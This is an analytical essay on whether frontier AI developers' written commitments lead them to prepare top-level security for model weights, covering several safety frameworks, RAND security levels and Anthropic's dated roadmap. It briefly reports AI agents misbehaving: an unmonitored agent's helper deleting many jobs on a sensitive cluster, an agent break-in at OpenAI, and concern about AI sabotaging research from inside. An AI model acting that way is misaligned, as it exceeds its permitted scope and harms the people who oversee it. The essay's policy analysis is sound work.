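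In the Carnegie Endowment primer, he argued that perfect foresight isn't necessary, because many different threats call for the same protections. His example was strong security for model weights. By 2026 he still thought weight security was extremely important, but he was no longer sure it was the best part of security to prioritise. This change of mind makes his earlier reply less convincing, at least for the kind of protection at issue here.

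Another reply is to make promises early and then improve them. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for early release and iteration, as AI companies do with their products. This suits policies and software, which a company can revise every few months, but not buildings, so an SL5 roadmap needs reviews before its most expensive steps, as in the earlier example. Each review is also an opportunity to cancel for bad reasons, which is another argument for giving the decision to someone outside management.

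A company may also promise less if it expects people to hold it to its word. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious original policy if he had known how strictly people would treat it. Some loss of ambition may be worth accepting, because a modest promise that a company keeps will lead to more shielded rooms than an ambitious one that it withdraws.

The more serious danger is that the company becomes less honest about its models. Williams and Freund report the argument that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly protections or even a pause. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure of this kind, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

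A commitment to prepare avoids most of this problem. Its steps fall due on calendar dates, whatever the company's models can do by then, so the company can't get out of them by understating a test result. The disadvantage is that the company may pay for protection it turns out not to need.

I think the most serious objection to the strong form of premise 4 is a selection problem. Karnofsky accepts that these policies depend on some people at the company taking them seriously. If a company made its promise only to look good, he expects the promise to have little effect and the company to drop it once it becomes inconvenient. The companies that most need a push are therefore the least likely to keep a promise, while those most likely to keep one have staff who would have pushed for the work anyway. Commitments should make the biggest difference at companies in between, where many people want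 better security but keep losing the argument over money.

### What counts as a multi-year roadmap

To test premise 4 against what companies have done, we need to know what a commitment to prepare would look like. For this purpose, a multi-year roadmap has four parts:

- a target security level;
- dated steps that reach more than 24 months ahead;
- an owner with the resources to carry them out;
- a consequence for missing a step.

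The 24 months match the usual construction time for a large American data centre, so a plan that covered less time could omit the completion of any data centre the company hasn't started building. The consequence only has to be bad enough that managers would rather do the work than face it, so it doesn't have to be a pause.

A plan that has everything except a consequence is a set of dated goals. It might still speed up the work, so it would count as evidence about the weak form. A company could also keep a complete roadmap secret, so the lack of a published one doesn't prove that nobody is preparing. However, the risk of public embarrassment wouldn't pressure a company to follow a secret plan.

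Suppose that two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each publish a security plan in January 2027.

| Part of the test | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target level | SL5 for one research site | "World-class protection against the most advanced threats" |
| Dated steps | Contract for secure accelerators by December 2027; shielded test hall by June 2028; building finished by December 2029; accelerators installed by December 2030 | Security review by June 2027; world-class protection by 2030 |
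| Owner with resources | The chief security officer, with $300 million for the first two years that only the board can cut | "Teams across the company" |
| Consequence | If a step is more than 90 days late, an outside auditor announces it, and Alder orders no chips for its other sites until the board approves a recovery plan | A progress update |

Birch's plan includes a date three years away but leaves unclear what has to exist by then, so it isn't a multi-year roadmap, though someone reading quickly might take it for one. Birch could complete its review on time, do nothing else until 2030 and then describe whatever it had as world-class.

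Alder could fail too. Its vendor might refuse to build the accelerators, or its board might rewrite the plan. But Alder would learn of a refusal by early 2028, in time to look for another vendor or change the design. The freeze on chip orders also gives the people who run Alder's commercial business a reason to help the chief security officer, because a late shielded hall would delay their expansion.

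## What safety frameworks require against state attackers, and the protection reached

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of these five has promised in its framework to be secure against top-tier state attackers by a specific date, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind use RAND's scale.

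### Five developers' policies

Google DeepMind's recommended security levels range from roughly SL2 to SL4, according to AI Lab Watch, which tracks developers' safety practices. The recommendation for models slightly short of automating AI research is SL3. AI Lab Watch complains that DeepMind doesn't say how it would reach these levels, gives outsiders no way to check, and repeatedly stresses that the levels are only recommendations.

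Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, calls for stronger controls at each of the company's own ratings, High and Critical, but does not refer to RAND's levels. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company would limit access to a critical-risk model to a small number of experts and protect the model from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI's August 2025 framework is meant to stop motivated thieves without state backing. The companies may have revised these frameworks since.

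Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for every frontier developer in another. SL4 appears only in the recommendations column.

| Policy | Level or standard | Trigger | Date | Status | Parts of the roadmap test it has |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, own plan | ASL-3 | A model that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Active since May 2025, with no later step | Company plan | Target and owner |
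| Anthropic, recommendation | Roughly SL4 | A model that replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind, or that automates research | None | Recommended, but binding on Anthropic in some competitive situations | Target, and sometimes a consequence |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A "Critical" standard, left for later | A Critical rating | None | Binding, though OpenAI can revise it | Consequence |
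| Google DeepMind | Roughly SL2 to SL4 | Several capability levels | None | Recommended | Target |
| Meta, 2025 | Whatever is feasible and practicable | Critical risk | None | Company policy | Consequence (development stops) |
| xAI, 2025 | Protection against non-state attackers | None | None | Company policy | Target, below state level |

No row has more than two of the four parts of a multi-year roadmap, and none has dated steps reaching 24 months ahead. This is unsurprising because if-then policies set no start date, and none of the five frameworks requires a company to work one out from its own forecasts.

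Anthropic comes closest to naming someone responsible. Its Responsible Scaling Officer must oversee the policy's implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". But the officer can only allocate resources to what the company plans to do, and the column listing the company's own plans gives no date for SL4.

### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Before February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. It dropped this commitment because of a collective action problem. If the most careful company pauses to improve its protections while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI develops, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

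The two columns differ most where SL5 would matter most. For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of its models will make anyone, including teams backed by top-tier states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It thinks this would probably take security roughly in line with SL4. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, log all critical AI development work, and have AI check the logs for threats. The research may well be useful, but a company could complete it without improving its security.

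The gap is clearer for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4 in this case, but its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

The collective action argument, like Karnofsky's escape clause, is a better reason for not promising a pause than for leaving preparation out of the column for Anthropic's own plans. Cost partly explains the omission. Anthropic also limits that column to what it expects to achieve regardless of what its rivals do, and it may doubt that it can reach SL4 without similar action from them.

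SL4 is also an odd match for the attackers in the recommendation. A top-tier state that wanted an automated researcher would presumably make stealing it one of its few top-priority operations, and only SL5 is meant to stop those.

Anthropic partly addresses this by making the required security level depend on which countries join a credible safety regime. A developer should protect itself against the strongest plausible attackers not bound by such a regime, and members would not have to treat one another as threats. SL4 might be enough if both the United States and China belonged, but the same reasoning would point to SL5 if China stayed out. A company that starts construction three years ahead can't know which will be needed, so it would have to build for SL5 or risk having too little protection.

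### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic binds itself to something like the recommendations in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, and it will delay until it can make it too.

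Suppose Anthropic had a six-month lead and needed two more years to reach SL4. Under the policy, it could pause for six months, lose its lead, and resume without SL4. If the buildings and chips were ready and activation took only six months, the same pause would be long enough to reach SL4. The promise to pause is therefore much more useful if a company has already prepared, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to prepare.

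Anthropic would also face a procedural obstacle if it carried on without the recommended protection, though a much smaller one than having to stop. Its regular risk reports must discuss whether it has crossed each threshold and whether it meets the matching standard. If it justified going ahead largely by citing the risks other developers create anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report explicitly.

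The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework but asks it to restore its commitments to pause and to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. Anthropic has also become less specific about safeguards. It says that lists of specific controls for future models proved too rigid, and it now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make. This leaves room for better ideas but gives an architect or a chip vendor very little to work from, because a company can't order buildings or hardware in advance when the only specification is "a strong argument".

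### How close the research threshold is

Anthropic counts research as automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and better algorithms together normally make training nine times more effective each year, they would have to make it 81 times more effective in a year.

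In July, Anthropic clarified that the second condition does not cover a case where AI tools contribute a great deal but only make up for the loss of other sources of progress. The overall pace stays the same, so the company hasn't crossed the threshold. This test is sensible for detecting runaway progress, but it is a poor way to decide when weights need protection, because a thief who could do twice as much research with a stolen model would want it whatever the industry's average pace.

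*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an internal test of how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and a newer model known only as Model 2 scored 62.8%. The company had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

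A developer in this position has little idea how much notice it will get. Two more increases as large as the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2 would take the score past 85%, but scores on a single test don't rise at a predictable rate. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* story, reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. If that part was the automated-research threshold, the SL4 recommendation already applies.

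Mowshowitz no longer takes any developer's thresholds literally. He expects a company to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed it if the danger is obvious. He thinks this has led to sensible release decisions so far. But it makes a threshold nearly useless to someone who has to decide in 2026 whether to order a building for 2029.

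### What happened when OpenAI reached "Critical"

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is one of the few frontier models to reach the top rating in its developer's framework. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

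So the framework specified when OpenAI would need a standard but not what the standard would contain. A security chief who read it in 2025 could not have worked out whether Critical would require a few more approvals or a new data centre, and would have had trouble asking for the money to build one.

OpenAI released Astra less than two months after first saying that it might be Critical. Either the company had done the slow work beforehand, or its safeguards for Astra were mainly ones it could put in place in weeks, such as the stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints it announced. The second explanation is much more likely, because outside reviews put the company at about SL3 three months later.

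OpenAI slowed its development in August because of the break-in by one of its agents, not because of the risk that someone would steal Astra.

Treating a hacking model this way is defensible, because a protection that took three years would probably arrive long after open models had caught up. This defence is much weaker for a model that automates research. If OpenAI also hasn't written its standard for that case when the model arrives, the company will again have only weeks or months to meet it.

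### The security Anthropic reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is the most informative public account of how a developer secures its model weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of all 186 pages, ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days, which are flaws the defender doesn't yet know about. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the bar for protecting against these attackers.

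The company lists ten controls, including limits on how fast data can leave, two-person approval for access to the weights, a rule that only approved programs may run, hardware security keys, and hourly re-authentication for the most privileged cloud accounts. Others include network segmentation, restrictions on where files may be stored, and monitoring for unusual activity.

Limits on outgoing data and two-person approval also appear in the draft SL5 standard. But Anthropic's list of ten controls includes no air gap, no shielded rooms and no accelerators that keep their host from reading the weights. Nearly everything on the list is software, configuration or procedure, which a company can put in place without waiting for a builder or a chip designer. Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of the controls from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how well those six work.

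In October 2024, seven months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic published an earlier set of plans, which it described as non-binding. They included fake model weights as bait for intruders, sweeps of its offices for surveillance equipment, and temporary instead of permanent access to the real weights. Most of these measures, too, can be completed in months. A company that prepares only for the next level on its own scale can make many such improvements without ever starting on the parts of SL5 that take years.

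When Anthropic widened its exclusion of insiders in May 2025, it argued that the dangers ASL-3 addressed did not justify protection against these insiders. Amateurs who wanted help with a biological weapon were more likely to get it through a widely shared jailbreak than through stolen weights, and relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights. Among the risks from automated research it considered at the time, the company worried mainly about AI systems sabotaging work from inside, which doesn't involve theft.

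That argument is fairly good for the threats it covers, but they do not include a state that recruits one of those few employees to get an automated researcher. The protections that Anthropic judged adequate for weapons advice now also guard Model 2, which the company uses in its own research. Mowshowitz describes its weight security as "still stuck at ASL-3".

Anthropic expects security to get harder for three reasons. The company keeps adding computing power from providers whose own security varies. AI is improving attackers' capabilities faster than defenders'. And as Anthropic gets better at checking its customers and preventing distillation, theft becomes more attractive to anyone who wants the model without its safeguards.

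Attackers' growing ability also undermines Anthropic's boundary between state attackers and others. Novel zero-day chains used to indicate a state attacker because few others could find them. A model with Critical hacking ability can find them too, so a criminal group with access to one might use an attack that Anthropic had assigned to states. RAND defines its security levels by the attackers they stop, so a developer that changes nothing could drop from SL3 to SL2, and a developer could improve its security and still stay at the same level.

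### The December reviews

On 4 December, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Faisal (2026) gives the fullest account in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied their security practices, said they were "not even fully" at that level. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both companies below SL3.

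Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks and what they spend on security. She thought they could do much more.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. The complaint is fair, because a reviewer who can't see a company's systems may rate its security too low by missing a good defence, or too high by missing a serious weakness. Brundage et al. (2026) find that outsiders lack reliable ways to check leading developers' security claims.

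But the complaint matters more for Anthropic's exact security level than for the question of state attackers. Anthropic had already said in August that it did not meet the bar for protection against states using novel attacks, and Faisal reports that it called its security not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's own staff do have access, so these statements are better evidence than RAND's rating is that the company had not reached SL5. They also make SL4 very unlikely. It remains uncertain whether Anthropic is slightly above or below SL3.

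The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is one possible reason for a rating just below SL3, because RAND's SL3 covers some insider attacks. Known incidents also suggest such a rating. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks. They did not get the weights, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

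In another incident, an employee gave an unmonitored AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Colleagues found out only because one of the agent's helper agents deleted a large number of jobs. A spy inside the company would benefit from the same gaps in monitoring, though neither incident was a theft of weights.

There is less evidence about OpenAI, which did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the story. Anthropic claims that no frontier developer can stop such attackers, but it can't inspect its rivals' systems, the same weakness it saw in RAND's reviews. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. OpenAI is unlikely to be two levels better than all these outsiders think, but they could easily miss a difference of half a level either way.

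Anthropic's policy already has a rule that might settle such disputes. Once the company has a highly capable model and publishes a heavily redacted risk report on it, at least one independent reviewer must see each part of the full report and comment publicly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review earlier, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report. A reviewer who read the withheld caveats would know more than RAND did, but less than someone who had tried to break in.

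### What the low level can reveal about commitments

Developers have been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, and more than three years later two of the leading developers are at about SL3. None of the five frameworks contained a multi-year commitment to SL5, or even to SL4, so this record is not evidence that such voluntary commitments fail.

Statisticians would describe this as a missing comparison. Let *A*₁ be the security level a company would have reached by December 2026 with a multi-year roadmap, and *A*₀ the level it would have reached without one. The effect of the roadmap is

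*A*₁ − *A*₀.

The reviews show only *A*₀, the level reached without a roadmap, which is about 3 for both companies. They are equally consistent with an effect of one level, if a roadmap would have taken the companies to level 4, and with no effect, if the companies would have ignored it or found the work impossible.

They bear a little on the strong form of premise 4, which predicts that companies without a commitment will start too late. A company that reached SL5 without a written commitment would have been strong evidence against it. No such company has appeared, but hardly anyone expected one by now. RAND published its scale in 2024 and judged SL5 impossible at the time, so a company that began a three-year programme that summer would not have finished by December 2026, even with a written commitment.

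Some invented probabilities show how weak this evidence is. Suppose someone gives the strong form a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, the chance of seeing nobody above SL3 by December 2026 is 99%. If it is false, the chance is still 95%, because the work takes so long. After seeing the reviews, that person should believe the strong form with probability

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 51%.

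Evidence about early steps would be more useful. Suppose the strong form has a 50% chance of being true, and an investigator then learns that no developer has asked a chip vendor for the features SL5 needs. If that finding is 90% likely when the strong form is true and 40% likely when it is false, the probability that the strong form is true rises to about 69%. Orders, budgets and building plans show whether a company has started, years before its security level changes, but most of them are confidential, and a company might be preparing in secret.

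Anthropic made detailed promises about weight security, named the attackers in scope and published a report when it activated ASL-3. OpenAI's framework was less specific about attackers, yet the reviews put both companies at about the same level. This rough comparison suggests that detailed promises may not make a large difference.

This counts slightly against a large effect. But RAND's levels are broad, so a company can improve a lot within one level, and the reviewers might not have noticed such an improvement. Promises at one company may also change what its rivals do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. He says other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. If OpenAI improved its security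 partly because of Anthropic's promises, comparing the two companies understates the effect.

Anthropic promised protection that excluded state attackers, and its current protection also excludes them. The promise may have determined how much the company built, or its managers may have promised only what they already intended to build, in which case the commitment made little difference. The May 2025 revision slightly supports the second explanation, since Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it declared the standard met.

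Developers sometimes act before making any promise. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. Anyone who later found that its behaviour matched its written policies might credit the policies, although the company had acted first. The pause shows that a developer can accept some commercial cost for safety without a specific promise to do so, but not that it would pay for a building it might not need for three years.

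Anthropic once promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In March 2025, about 18 months after the first version of the policy, it dropped this promise as needlessly complicated, because dangerous capabilities don't arrive in groups that match its levels. This is some evidence that a company will abandon a forward-looking promise when it becomes awkward. But the promise only covered writing tests, which takes a few people some months, and it didn't commit Anthropic to a budget, a site or a contract with a chip vendor.

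## Anthropic's dated security goals and what became of them

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the closest thing to a direct test of premise 4. Published alongside the company's main policy since February 2026, it sets dated goals for security, safeguards against misuse, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and public policy. Some of the security work concerns the world's best-resourced attackers, so the roadmap's history shows what one developer did after setting public deadlines for this kind of work.

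Anthropic may revise the goals. It says it will try not to make them less ambitious only because it can't achieve them, but it can still change its priorities. A busy company can nearly always say it chose to do something else first. Full-time staff, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the full text. Outsiders get a redacted version with a log of changes and an archive of old goals, so they can follow the dates much better than the technical details.

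### The original goals

Anthropic's *Previous goals* archive preserves the wording of goals the company has finished or changed. The first set dates from 19 February 2026. Mowshowitz listed the later deadlines in his review of the new policy.

| Goal | Original deadline | Position on 19 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April and, in Anthropic's view, complete by 30 September |
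| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March, with no dated goal to follow it |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Finished by 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave | 1 October 2026 | Mostly carried out, then retired |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October |
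| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Record all critical AI development work and have AI check the records | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Make a strong majority of a long list of security improvements ("leveling up across the board") | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

This is a good record, and not all of the goals were easy. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would meet the jailbreak goal, because it was a research problem. The company built an automated system and compared it with human bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons filters. The system did at least as well as the best human entry in all 24 combinations. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

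Anthropic picks goals that it considers ambitious yet achievable, and the longest of these ran for a little over 16 months. Nobody could finish a shielded research site or a new accelerator in that time. A goal could cover only an early step in such a project, such as signing an agreement with a chip vendor, and none of the eight headline goals did. Anthropic's success with software and reports is therefore weak evidence of whether a deadline would keep it paying for a building.

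Anthropic reasonably argues that security depends on the weakest link and that it has to get many small things right. But another weakness of the "leveling up" goal is that a company can declare it met after completing a strong majority of a list, having left the slowest items until last.

### Which long shots Anthropic chose

In February, Anthropic named seven candidates for its moonshot projects. Two dealt directly with parts of SL5 that take a long time to put in place. One was a study of whether confidential computing could protect models throughout their development, which would help a company decide what to ask of a chip vendor. The other was a trial of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk jobs.

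Anthropic also considered having everyone, including researchers, use models through an interface that never exposed the weights. Other candidates were extra protection for its most valuable research ideas, AI tools for finding and fixing security flaws, and software that learns to flag unusual behaviour by staff or programs.

By 2 April Anthropic had chosen two projects. The first was a "mock secure research environment", which would show what daily work might look like under extreme security. The second was "provable inference", a way of checking which model produced an answer. Only the first was on the list. Anthropic then replaced the goal of starting projects with more detailed goals for these two.

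Anthropic may have pursued some of the other ideas without publishing a deadline. But its public moonshot goals included no date for work on chips or vetting, although both can take years and can start before a building is ready.

### The mock research environment

The mock environment was supposed to simulate isolated networks at a very small scale, with a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. Anthropic wanted to know how much productivity its staff would lose. Phase 1, due on 15 May, included only an inventory of the necessary components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. The company said it might then set the project aside, depending on what it learned.

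On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September. It wanted to put the resources into general security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. A task it had planned to finish in six weeks would now take up to six months.

Those general improvements were also a roadmap goal, with a deadline almost 14 months away. Anthropic's managers ordered the work by what they judged more valuable, not by the public deadlines. They put the improvements ahead of the goal due in ten days, then changed that goal's date to fit.

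On 19 October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and looked at the systems with the longest lead times that would have to change for air-gapped work. It had also made its inventory of controls and begun introducing those controls in its real systems. In some ways this went further than Phase 1, which required no prototype.

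Physical security got much less attention. Anthropic said it had prioritised other work over physical controls to match the isolated networks. This was consistent with the Phase 1 goal, which required only an inventory and an analysis, but it left a large gap in the project as the company had first described it. Shielded rooms are among the parts of SL5 most likely to take years. A software trial can't show how long they take to build, or how well researchers work in a windowless room without their phones.

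The productivity results could still be very useful, because few organisations other than a leading developer could measure realistically how much SL5 would slow research. It makes sense to measure this before ordering a building. However, Anthropic's October summary gave no figures for lost productivity, cost or lead time, so other developers would have to repeat the experiment to learn the results.

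### Doubts about isolated networks

When Anthropic postponed Phase 1 in May, it also wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

At first sight, this strongly supports premises 2 and 3. A leading developer with inside knowledge of its own systems had looked at a central part of SL5 and thought it would probably take longer than the time available. The developer had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty. Its estimate also fits the SL5 Task Force's hope of making SL5 possible in 2028 or 2029.

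But Anthropic may have doubted that the network was "feasible" either because it would take too long to set up or because researchers would lose too much productivity on it. An earlier start solves only the first problem. The company spent most of its effort over the next few months measuring productivity, which suggests that lost productivity was a large part of the doubt.

Anthropic also put general hardening first, which is not the course the argument supports. That order is sensible if powerful AI arrives on the early schedule, before an isolated network could be finished. But a company that reasons this way every year may never build the network. Suppose the network takes three years and the company always expects powerful AI within two. It will reject the project in 2026, 2027 and 2028. If powerful AI then arrives in 2030, the company will have no network, although one begun in 2026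 would have been ready in 2029.

A company can avoid this by planning for a range of dates. For example, if it thinks there is a 40% chance that powerful AI will arrive after 2029, a network that opens in 2029 will probably be too late to be useful, but it may still be worth building.

In October, Anthropic said it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". This could easily be consistent with the doubt in May, although it sounds like a reversal. Systems that only run finished models are much easier to isolate than systems for training and studying new ones, for the same reasons that RAND's inference-only design is simpler than a full SL5 network. Anthropic gave no date and did not say whether "isolated" would mean a complete air gap.

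If the plan succeeds soon, it will be evidence that at least one useful form of isolation doesn't take years. That would count against premise 2 for inference sites, where it was already doubtful, but we would learn much less about networks where companies train their next models. Success would also show the value of a cheap early study, since Anthropic might otherwise have kept treating isolation as a single project that was out of reach.

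### Checking which model answered

The other moonshot deals with sabotage. An intruder who can't steal a model might alter it after training, or change its answers on their way to the user. An AI company that relies on models for its own research would be highly vulnerable to this. Anthropic wanted a way to "sign" a model's outputs so that it could trace each one to a specific set of weights.

By October, Anthropic had a prototype that ran on its production systems and checked that outputs came from the intended weights. While building it, the company also began signing all its internal token traffic, the text passing between its models and other programs. The signatures, which reveal any later change to the text, soon exposed a rare but harmless fault. Anthropic considered this goal fully achieved.

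It also renamed the project "inference verification", because the old name, "provable inference", suggested a narrower method than it thought necessary. A cryptographic proof is the strictest way to check an answer, but other methods take less computation. For instance, a trusted machine can rerun a sample of requests and compare the results, allowing for small numerical differences between chips.

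FlashProve, a research prototype that seems to be separate from the production system, shows how demanding the strict version is. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a model and can then prove that a given response came from it. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, so the person checking one learns nothing about the secret weights.

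*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports test results for Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is nearly 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

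Proving an answer costs 72 times the normal amount, so nobody is going to prove every answer. But a company that proved one in a thousand, chosen at random, would add only about 7% to its computing costs. These checks could expose an attacker who had replaced the whole model, though they would probably miss someone who altered a few answers.

This moonshot provides little evidence about lead times. Anthropic went from choosing the project to having a working prototype in six months, without a new building or chip. Some people count formal proofs and similar research among the slow parts of high-assurance security, so this project's speed is encouraging. But the word "moonshot" is broad enough to include technically ambitious goals that don't involve the things that take years.

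### Less than nine months ahead

In October 2026, the furthest security deadline on Anthropic's roadmap was 1 July 2027, under nine months away. That deadline had been a little over 16 months away when Anthropic first published the goals, and the company had not added a later one. To cover the next 24 months, the October version would have needed a deadline after October 2028.

The roadmap is a fairly short-range set of dated goals and also lacks most of the other parts of a multi-year roadmap. It refers to the world's best-resourced attackers but sets no target such as SL4 or SL5. The moonshot goals had no named owner or specified budget, though the main policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer generally responsible for resources. If Anthropic misses a date, it has to explain this in public and give itself a poor grade, which creates some pressure but much less than a freeze on new chip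 orders would.

Mowshowitz nevertheless described it as containing "aspirational goals on long timelines". Sixteen months is long in an industry that releases new models every few months, but shorter than a typical large data centre takes to build.

Anthropic's own forecast makes the short horizon look worse. The company considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including AI research teams. This forecast appeared in the February version, and Anthropic kept it in May and in October, when early 2027 was less than three months away.

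The company expected to have met most of its goals by that point, including the moonshots, better jailbreak testing, automated investigations and closer monitoring of its own AI development. It did not list "leveling up across the board", the main effort to harden its systems, which isn't due until July. So if automated research arrived at the earliest date Anthropic takes seriously, the company would still be working on its general security improvements and would have no dated goals beyond them.

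"Plausible as soon as" is weaker than a prediction, and Anthropic may expect automated research somewhat later. Outsiders have had trouble checking its reasoning about the risk. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR, which had seen some non-public material, did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. Uncertainty about how close the threshold is makes it more valuable to have started preparing.

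If AI progress is about to speed up dramatically, a company may do better to set goals a few months at a time, because plans for 2029 may be worthless by the time anyone acts on them. This works for software, but a company with short-range goals will never get as far as ordering a building unless somebody also keeps a longer plan.

One of the October changes could lead to such a plan. Anthropic is now building its own data centres, so it added data-centre physical security to its general hardening goal, along with platform security for the machines it runs directly. The new goal could be more useful for SL5 than either moonshot if it influences the design of those buildings, for instance by reserving space for shielding. Better fences and guards alone would help mainly against ordinary intruders.

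Anthropic hopes that other developers will publish roadmaps it can learn from. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI discussed earlier set no dates for stronger security, though any of them could put such dates in a separate document, as Anthropic does, or keep them private. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, but its 2025 framework set no date for protecting them. The evidence on dated security goals therefore comes mainly from one company over ten months, which is very little to base a general conclusion on.

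### Two readings of the record

A supporter of written goals can point out that Anthropic did real work on slow problems. It started both moonshots within six weeks of publishing the goal. It finished Phase 1 of the mock environment even though it had grown sceptical of isolated networks and had already warned that it might drop the project. An unpublished study with doubtful prospects and no customers is easily dropped when people are busy, but Anthropic would have had to report dropping this one in a public log.

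The AI safety organisation FAR.AI wrote in *AViD Workshop 2026* that Anthropic had "publicly committed" to developing a prototype of provable inference, although Anthropic had called its roadmap goals "not hard commitments". If other people treat a goal as a promise, missing it does some damage to the company's reputation, however the policy is worded.

A sceptic can reply that the record is almost exactly what the lead-time argument predicts. Urgent work displaced slow work within five weeks of the projects' start, and other work then displaced the physical side of the mock environment. When the moonshots ended, Anthropic set no new dated goal for the next stage, although it had said it would set new goals whenever it achieved old ones. It started introducing the controls on its list, but set no public deadline for finishing.

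Anthropic might have done the same studies without a roadmap, since the people who proposed them already worked there. The postponement is more informative than the completion because it records a choice Anthropic made between near-term and long-term work, and the reason for it.

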